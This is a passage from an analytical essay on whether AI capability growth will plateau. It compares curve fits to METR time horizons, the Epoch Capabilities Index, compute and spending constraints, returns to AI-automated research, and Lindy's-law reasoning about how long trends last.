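An exponential refitted to the horizons METR had published by then, measured in minutes, has an error of about 90. So the different fitting methods account for roughly four-fifths of the gap between the errors of 340 and 27. The sigmoid still fits better, but it has one more adjustable number and does badly on the older systems, giving GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds when METR's estimate at the time was about five minutes.

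Fitting the logarithm of the horizon is better here because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. One estimate of 12 hours has an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, while GPT-4's horizon is uncertain only by minutes. A fit in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the least certain estimates.

The same mismatch had already led to the opposite conclusion. In 2025 a contributor to an online forum reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's data much better than an exponential did, but had fitted the hyperbola to raw horizons and the exponential to logarithms. When another user refitted the exponential to raw horizons, its error fell to about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to logarithms, and the first contributor accepted the correction. The second user added that a double exponential and a sigmoid looked about as good as the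 exponential, although these curves imply completely different futures.

### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a slowdown. Since OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024, developers have trained systems to reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability a system already has:

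horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid, and γ1 and γ2 are constants fitted to the data. In this fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was already flattening when reasoning was introduced, and reasoning kept the total growing.

The mean squared error of this model is 204, compared with 512 when flexible curves replace the two sigmoids and 2,875 when exponentials do. The figure of 2,875 is not good evidence against exponential growth, because the version with exponentials becomes METR's curve when γ2 is close to zero, and that curve has an error of only 340. The much larger error must come from the fitting method, since Ge and colleagues fitted these versions to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons.

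They support the idea with a theorem about products of sigmoids. Take k logistic curves with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points are α apart, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and α is at least 2. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, the product keeps growing roughly exponentially, but at a falling rate. After the last, it lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

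The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Each factor grows at a rate close to 1 until it nears its inflection point, and at a rate close to 0 well after that point. The product's growth rate is therefore roughly the number of factors that have not yet reached their inflection points. The table shows this for four sigmoids with inflection points at times 4, 8, 12 and 16.

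| Time | Sigmoids yet to turn | Growth rate of the product | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 14 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.7 |

This product can look exponential on an ordinary chart until just before it flattens, but on a logarithmic chart it bends downwards from the first inflection point, and its doubling time quadruples before the last. In METR's data the doubling time has instead shortened, and the figure since 2024 is less than half that for the whole period since 2019. The simple form of the theorem therefore doesn't describe what happened.

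The equation that Ge and colleagues fitted can describe it, because of the 1 inside the bracket. The bracket stays close to 1 until reasoning starts to matter, then rises and levels off. Such a technology speeds up growth when it arrives. If equally powerful technologies kept arriving, growth could stay exponential, as Kurzweil expects of successive computing paradigms. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI researchers will make another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that answering this requires knowledge of the field, and they don't attempt an answer.

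### How later systems compare with the sigmoid

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their simple sigmoid, but it is twice the curve's height at the inflection point. On the task set they used, METR's estimates were 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so the ceiling is near 200. Refitting the curve with the inflection point held at 6 June gives a ceiling of about 205 minutes, or a little under three and a half hours, with almost the same error that Ge and colleagues reported.

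Claude Opus 4.5 had passed this ceiling before the preprint appeared. It came out five days after the last system in the preprint's sample, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so this result alone didn't refute the curve.

Opus 4.6 followed with a horizon of about 12 hours, but it was measured on the new task set, where horizons came out higher. GPT-5 went from 137 minutes on the old tasks to 214 on the new ones. Raising the fitted sigmoid's ceiling by the same factor gives about 5.3 hours. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, and its 95% interval starts at 5.3 hours. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is at least three times the adjusted ceiling. These results are strong evidence against the fitted sigmoid.

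*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the Pennsylvania curve first in its list of misidentified sigmoids. The curve was biased, as such fits usually are, towards an inflection point near the latest data.

METR's original exponential also turned out too low. If a horizon of 162 minutes in November 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about five and a half hours by July 2026. The base-and-reasoning model gives similar values up to that month, so the systems of early 2026 were well above both curves. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and a one in five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

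These misses count against particular curves but don't refute Ge and colleagues' more cautious claim that fifteen data points can't rule out a plateau. A sigmoid with a higher ceiling would have fitted both the older and the newer systems.

### Why the unit changes the shape

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. A statistical model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each benchmark, fitted to match the actual scores as closely as possible. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for IQ.

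| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 times as long |
| Doublings above one minute | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 more |
| ECI | 126 | 150 | 24 points more |

Time horizons curve steeply upwards on a chart with a linear scale, while the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, at about 15 points a year. The table shows that the two measures mostly agree. Each doubling of the horizon goes with a rise of about four ECI points, so 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 100 days. The curves differ in shape because the ECI behaves like the logarithm of the horizon.

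Neither unit is clearly the right measure of ability. Hours are easy to understand, and employers pay for work by the hour. But if each extra hour of horizon represented the same gain in ability, the step from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Hardly anyone who used both systems would agree. The ECI avoids this result, but the distances on its scale depend on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between ability and test scores. Another plausible curve would leave the ranking much the same but change the gaps between systems.

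Whether a curve has an inflection point therefore depends on the unit. A logistic curve in minutes has one, but its logarithm bends downwards throughout. Growth can also slow on the ECI while a chart of horizons in hours still curves steeply upwards. If the ECI rose by 7.5 points a year instead of 15, horizons would still double about every 200 days.

Bounded scores are even less suitable for finding a ceiling. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it must flatten as systems approach that level, even if their ability is still growing quickly.

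The unit of measurement matters less for warnings about dangerous thresholds. It doesn't affect whether a system can carry out a particular cyberattack, although a forecast of when the system will be able to do so depends on which trend line researchers extend.

### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2. It compares eight types of curve by hindcasting and judges them mainly on how well they predicted the following six months.

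Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for systems without reasoning and one for systems with it. The reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On METR's measure, this means that growth shifted from one exponential to a faster one.

The eight curves also included a hyperbola. Epoch AI found that, on any single measure, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one, so it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. This evidence is too weak to support a forecast of infinite ability at a finite date, which a hyperbola implies.

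The analysis was a better test for acceleration than for slowdown. Only two of the eight curves, the pair of lines and the line with a single break, allow progress to slow, and none of the eight is a sigmoid. The pair of lines did best, and its second line was steeper, so slower progress wasn't hidden in the data up to early 2026. A gradual slowdown that had only just begun would have been hard to detect.

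The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have done little to train systems for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning systems to compare with later ones. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks.

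Some critics suspect that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones are whole projects that may require many steps in a row to go right. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore produce a large gain in projects completed. Scores would then rise faster once systems moved from the short tasks to the long ones, even if underlying progress were steady. The ECI has a similar problem, because many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are the strengths of the newer systems. The two measures are therefore not fully independent evidence of an acceleration.

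Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both attribute much of the recent growth to reasoning, but they disagree about whether to extrapolate that trend or expect it to flatten. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* falls between them. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets.

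### How hard is a longer task?

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from how often the systems solved it, and allowed some doublings of human time to add more difficulty than others.

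The relation was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by dividing METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, setting each group aside in turn and predicting the results on it. Their predictions were better than those from METR's type of curve on all twelve scores they used. Most of the improvement was for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction has little effect on the latest part of the trend.

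Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their model also gives each system an ability score that isn't measured in human time, and after rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. The steady trend on METR's logarithmic chart therefore also appears with a different method. It may be better to read the trend as a steady rise in ability, and to treat the conversion into hours as a further, less certain step.

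Converting ability into time horizons could mislead people about a ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the current relationship between task length and difficulty need not hold for longer tasks. If difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 hours, horizons will seem to level off even though ability is growing as before. Horizons will jump without any breakthrough if difficulty hardly rises beyond that point.

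### Above sixteen hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks. METR needs many tasks near a given length to tell whether a system succeeds at half of them, and its longest tasks take about 30 hours. Cotra notes that very long tasks are few and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. A system that solves nearly all of the tasks might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, so a flat line on this chart after Mythos Preview would not be evidence of a slowdown.

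*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but AI systems do less well at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results show a lower level of ability in such work, but a single round of tests can't establish whether that ability is growing more slowly.

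According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, another METR study from the same month found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the most direct recent evidence against a slowdown, but it covers only one company and uses a scale built from benchmarks.

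Data from everyday work point to slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored tests leave out. Four months is too short to distinguish a flattening curve from a slower exponential. But forecasts about jobs or research depend on how AI performs at this kind of work, so extending METR's line may give dates that are much too early.

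### Which ceilings are still possible?

METR's data make a ceiling of three to five hours on its software tasks very unlikely, but they provide little evidence about how far above 16 hours the ceiling lies. If horizons follow a logistic curve and now stand at 16 hours, a ceiling of 100 hours would have reduced the growth rate by 16%, lengthening a doubling time of 89 days to 106. That 17-day difference is smaller than the 20-day shift caused by METR's change of tasks alone. A ceiling of 100,000 hours, about fifty years of full-time work, would have reduced the growth rate by less than one part in 6,000. No measurement of AI could yet distinguish between these two ceilings.

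Even the higher of these ceilings would not be far away in time. At 89 days per doubling, a 16-hour horizon reaches the inflection point of the 100-hour curve in about five months and that of the 100,000-hour curve in less than three years.

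## Can the limits on AI growth be worked out from its causes?

AI's growth so far is consistent with ceilings that differ by a factor of a thousand, so forecasters have also studied what drives the growth. Developers use more chips every year, and they find better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Anyone who knew how long both factors could keep growing could forecast AI ability without fitting a curve to its past growth.

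### The inputs and what constrains them

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the inputs to AI are growing. The table gives the main ones, with the constraint likely to matter first.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in large training runs | 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 | money and chips |
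| Computing capacity of all AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | factories, memory chips, electricity |
| Staff at leading developers | 2- to 3-fold a year, 2023–2025 | skilled people |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold a year (estimates run from 2.5 to 10) | new ideas, chips for experiments |
| Data | no good estimate | high-quality examples |

Training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. Developers can sustain this for a while by putting a larger share of their chips into one run. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. It could have made its final runs up to ten times larger by giving up the experiments, but it couldn't have repeated that increase. Longer runs don't help much either. Epoch AI researchers point out that chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer often does better to wait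 and start a shorter run later.

The research organisation Forethought estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about a hundredfold. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the energy per operation halves every two years, AI's electricity use will grow about 2.3-fold a year and reach that limit in five and a half years. Local opposition can stop individual projects much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data centres that developers abandoned for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

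Shortages of chips and buildings already affect the industry. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its 2026 investment budget to higher memory prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). That money buys no extra computing, so growth in spending overstates growth in chips. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Microsoft later spent less than analysts expected because suppliers delivered data centre capacity late, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

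Some researchers argue that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data, while others argue that better algorithms mainly let developers get more from the data they have. Filtering bad text out of a training set is probably a one-time gain, but developers can keep making new practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI systems may be able to help. Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't estimate when data might run short.

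### How long can spending grow at this rate?

The Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reports puts capital spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $410 billion in 2025 and $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. The world economy will produce about $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which is 170 times as much as the four firms plan to spend. If their spending grows by a factor of 1.77 every year, the number of years it takes to multiply by 170 is

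t = ln 170 / ln 1.77 ≈ 9

The same formula gives the date for any smaller share of world output.

| Share of 2026 world output | Annual spending | Years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 0.9 |
| 5% | $6.2 trillion | 3.8 |
| 10% | $12.4 trillion | 5.0 |
| 25% | $31 trillion | 6.6 |
| 100% | $123.6 trillion | 9.0 |

The details make little difference to the result. Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* reports International Monetary Fund projections that the world economy is growing by about 3% a year. Allowing for this adds about half a year to the time AI spending would take to equal world output. The 2025 spending total also varies with what analysts include. The company figures in The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) add up to only $360 billion for 2025. That would mean spending doubled in 2026 and, at that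 rate, would equal world output in a little over seven years.

Four companies can't spend everything the world produces, so growth in their spending must slow within a decade. It will almost certainly slow well before then, because even a quarter of world output is roughly what the whole world now invests, including in houses, roads and factories.

The firms' finances are a nearer constraint. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. To keep increasing their investment, the firms have to earn more from it or raise money from outside. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising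 $95 billion. Investors may provide the money because sales are also growing quickly. Google's cloud revenue, for example, has more than doubled in a year.

Percentage growth in spending may already be slowing. Goldman (2026) puts the 2024 total at just over $200 billion, so spending roughly doubled in 2025, before the 77% rise planned for 2026. Fitzgerald's figures imply a 2024 total of about $250 billion, in which case spending grew by about 64% in 2025 and growth would speed up in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars in 2027, a rise of about 37%. Bank of America's estimate of $1,163 billion, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), would mean a rise of nearly 60%, though it may cover more companies. Either would be very fast growth, but slower than in 2026.

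### What happens to ability when spending slows

When annual spending stops growing, the number of chips in use keeps rising for several years. Google expects its servers to last about six years. If spending has grown by 77% a year and then levels off, the chips in use are at first worth about 2.2 years of current spending, because most of the older ones were bought when budgets were much smaller. Six years later they are worth six years of spending, or 2.7 times as much. New chips also do more computing per dollar.

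Algorithms can improve as well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that matching GPT-2 on a standard test of predicting text now takes one seven-hundredth of the computation it took in 2019. According to Fitzgerald, Meta expects to cut the cost of running its Muse system more than tenfold in the next year, though this is a company's hope for its own product.

The effect on ability can be estimated roughly. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues find that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points each time computation grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that more efficient algorithms count for as much as extra computation. The table applies the per-doubling figure to several growth rates.

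| Computation grows each year by | Efficiency grows each year by | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 17 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 12 |
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 8 |
| no growth | 3-fold | 7 |
| no growth | no growth | 0 |

The rise in the first row is close to the actual rise of about 15 points a year, which suggests that these two inputs explain most of the recent trend. In the fourth row, developers add no more chips, but ability still rises at about half its recent rate.

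That row may be too optimistic, because developers need chips to discover better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends only on how much computation researchers can use for experiments. Under that assumption, growth in efficiency slows in proportion to growth in computation, as in the third row, and so does growth in METR's time horizons. Halving the growth rate of computation would then lengthen the time horizons' doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

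Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, under which its computation grows more slowly from about 2028. Compared with simply extending the trend, the slowdown would delay the date when AI first completes half of month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and the date when it first completes 80% of them by seven years. They also studied two families of AI systems, each trained with one set of algorithms at several sizes. The relation between computation and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top.

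The assumption of strict proportionality has not held up well, since growth in time horizons sped up after 2024 with no sign that growth in computation sped up by nearly as much. The model leaves out new ways of using the same chips, such as reasoning.

There is a further reason to doubt that algorithms could keep improving on a fixed number of chips. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that many past improvements save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. In an extreme version, ability is

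C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers build larger machines. But researchers may have found improvements that work at large scale simply because they expected larger machines. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, they would have good reason to look for another kind.

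### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers have recently relied on methods that are expensive to extend. He concludes in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that reinforcement learning improves AI much less for each increase in computation than earlier training methods did, and that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from letting systems compute for longer each time someone uses them. He also concludes that the cost of having AI do a task may be rising faster than the length of the tasks it can do.

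The first conclusion follows from how the methods work. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a system learns from every word it tries to predict. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right, so it gets far less information from the same amount of computation.

Developers didn't notice the expense at first because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total computation. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in early 2026 that developers could increase it about tenfold before reaching that point, and perhaps tenfold again with computers they could already afford. He therefore expected a slight slowdown in 2026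 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Running a system for longer on each task has a different drawback, because customers pay for the extra computation every time. Suppose a system does a one-hour task for $5 and needs ten times the computation for a two-hour task. The two-hour task then costs $50, so each hour of human work replaced costs $25 instead of $5. After a few more doublings of task length at this rate, the system would cost more than a person.

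Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, however, so a task that is too expensive this year may be cheap in two years. Ord also allows that developers may find a new method to scale up, and says that METR's time horizons could keep rising because cost counts for little in the tests. Whether the cost of doing the same work keeps falling in 2027 would therefore be a better test of his argument than the time horizons, which are a poor one. He suggests that adding computation will matter perhaps half as much as it used to, but does not predict a plateau.

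### When research would speed itself up

All these forecasts could be too low if AI takes over the work of AI researchers. Developers could then increase their research effort without hiring anyone, and every improvement would make the AI researchers better or cheaper. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of this research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which is about their current length.

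Growth does not necessarily speed up because of this feedback. A standard equation from the economics of research is

A' = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the software's efficiency, and A' is how fast it improves. R is research effort, λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When research effort grows steadily, each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. Economists call λ/β the return to research, r.

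Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate A'/A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as efficiency improves if λ is larger than β. This is the same as r being above 1, which means that each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency.

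The table shows the difference this makes when the first doubling takes a year and λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

| Return to research (r) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.8 years |

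If r is 0.5, growth keeps slowing, although AI does all the research and progress never stops. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after about three and a half years. Real software could not improve without limit, if only because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. r would have to fall as software approached the best possible program.

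The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues showed in 2020 that ideas get harder to find in fields from farming to semiconductors. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This establishes only that β is above zero, though people often cite it as evidence against explosive progress. Eighteen times as many researchers is about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same period. The return to research on chips was therefore about 5, well above the threshold. Research on crops returned far less. Whether AI can sustain its own acceleration depends on whether its returns are more like those for chips or those for crops.

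### Estimates for AI in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for AI by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so r is about 1, exactly at the threshold. But AI doesn't yet do all the research, so they use a broader condition that includes how much AI helps:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

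With r equal to 1, each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. That compounds to roughly a tenfold rise over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 2026 system Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

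They think the fourfold figure is too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and researchers' work is only one part of research. The 9% figure is an average since early 2025, so the latest gains may be larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The conclusion is also sensitive to how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows well. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, but keeps their figure for the growth of research effort.

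| Growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold a year | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9% is already enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement again, because the same progress would then have taken more work. In a note on the paper, METR researchers who worked on it call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

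Forecasters disagree about how likely such an acceleration is. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and people with a record of accurate forecasting gave 8%. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes a possible feedback loop that produces three to five years of progress in less than one. Efficiency now triples each year, doubling about every seven and a half months. To fit five years of that progress into one, it would have to double about every six and a half weeks.

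Several things could end such an acceleration soon after it begins. If AI speeds up only some of the necessary work, the rest will limit overall progress. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think the agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

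Experiments are another possible bottleneck. If researchers need chips to test each idea, a million AI researchers with no additional chips would mostly be waiting for results. Epoch AI researchers have studied these limits and don't find them clearly strong enough to prevent very fast improvement.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which feedback can become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone sees progress speed up. Harder problems can later end the acceleration. When companies share improvements, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold for self-sustaining feedback even if no single company does. Steady growth today is therefore little evidence that the feedback will stay weak, and a sudden acceleration would not show much about how long it will last.

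### Forethought's estimate of the final ceiling

Forethought asks how far effective compute could grow if only physical limits stopped it.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) | 12 |
| Better chips | 2 with present designs, 6 near Landauer's limit | 18 |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 9 more | 32 |

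The software figure starts from the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations while it learns over a lifetime. Forethought guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 using 10^29 operations. If each operation is equally useful, software has at least five orders of magnitude of improvement left. Forethought then adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives studying, their study material could be better, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best design for a brain. The first five orders depend on a rough comparison, and the other four to ten are largely judgement.

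For chips, Forethought assumes that a simple arithmetic operation has to erase about ten bits. If the operation has to erase a thousand, and switches need extra energy to work reliably, the room for improvement in energy efficiency shrinks from six orders of magnitude to two or three, which is not much more than Forethought allows for present designs.

Forethought gets its five orders of magnitude for production on Earth by multiplying a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold rise in energy supply. That much energy is about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Capturing that much is physically possible, but no one would expect people to accept it.

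Software alone could therefore have enormous room to improve. If each doubling still added 4.5 ECI points so far beyond any existing system, twelve orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would add about 180 points, more than seven times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Efficiency would still reach that limit in 25 years if it grew threefold a year, and in twelve years if it grew tenfold.

The causes of growth are much more informative about the next few years. According to Fitzgerald, Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so growth in computing is unlikely to halt suddenly. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, the ECI would rise by about 28 points in four years with no growth in computation, and by about 68 if computation keeps growing at its recent pace. Even 28 points is more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For progress to plateau before 2030, computation would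 have to stop growing and algorithms would have to stop improving. Strong feedback could push growth above this range.

By contrast, Forethought's totals for the final ceiling range from 12 to 32 orders of magnitude, and its software range alone spans a factor of a million. Forethought also deliberately leaves out regulation, diminishing returns and other constraints, any of which could set the actual limit.

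## What should be assumed when the ceiling is unknown?

Forethought's estimates of how much AI could still grow range from 12 to 32 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues showed that early data indicate the growth rate but hardly anything about the ceiling, so past growth can't narrow that range. People who make decisions about AI still have to make some assumption about the ceiling.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend, as when an engineer works out the top speed of a type of jet engine. When forecasters lack that understanding, he proposes that they default to Lindy's law and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

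### Where the 22% comes from

Alexander imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visit would have to fall in the last hour of a wait that long. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the formula for this kind of reasoning in 1993. Suppose an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of something. The chance that its age is at most a fraction X of its total duration is then X. For example, there is a one in four chance that at most a quarter of its life has passed, which would leave at least three times its present age still to come. In general,

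P(future ≥ Y × age) = 1/(1 + Y)

The geyser that erupted ten minutes ago has a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of erupting within the hour.

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, when most people say the "scaling era" began, so it is seven years old. For two more years, Y is 2/7, so the chance that the trend lasts at least that long is 7/9. The chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%.

| Further years | Chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts at least that long |
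|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 25% |
| 63 | 10% |
| 693 | 1% |

For a trend that has lasted seven years, the median remaining duration is seven years, but the mean is infinite. The chance of lasting a given total time halves each time that total doubles, so each doubling adds the same amount to the mean. Even if every trend had to end within a million years, the mean remaining duration would be about 83 years.

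Alexander states Lindy's law as a claim about how long a process lasts "on average". *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, shows that the average remaining life can be proportional to age only if long durations are rarer than Gott's formula implies. If the two are equal, the chance that a process continues for at least Y times its current age is 1/(1 + Y)². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is less than three years. Alexander evidently means the median, since he uses that word in the geyser example, but a reader who takes "on average" literally should be much less confident that the trend will last.

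### Caves's objection

Gott thought of his rule while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, and he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

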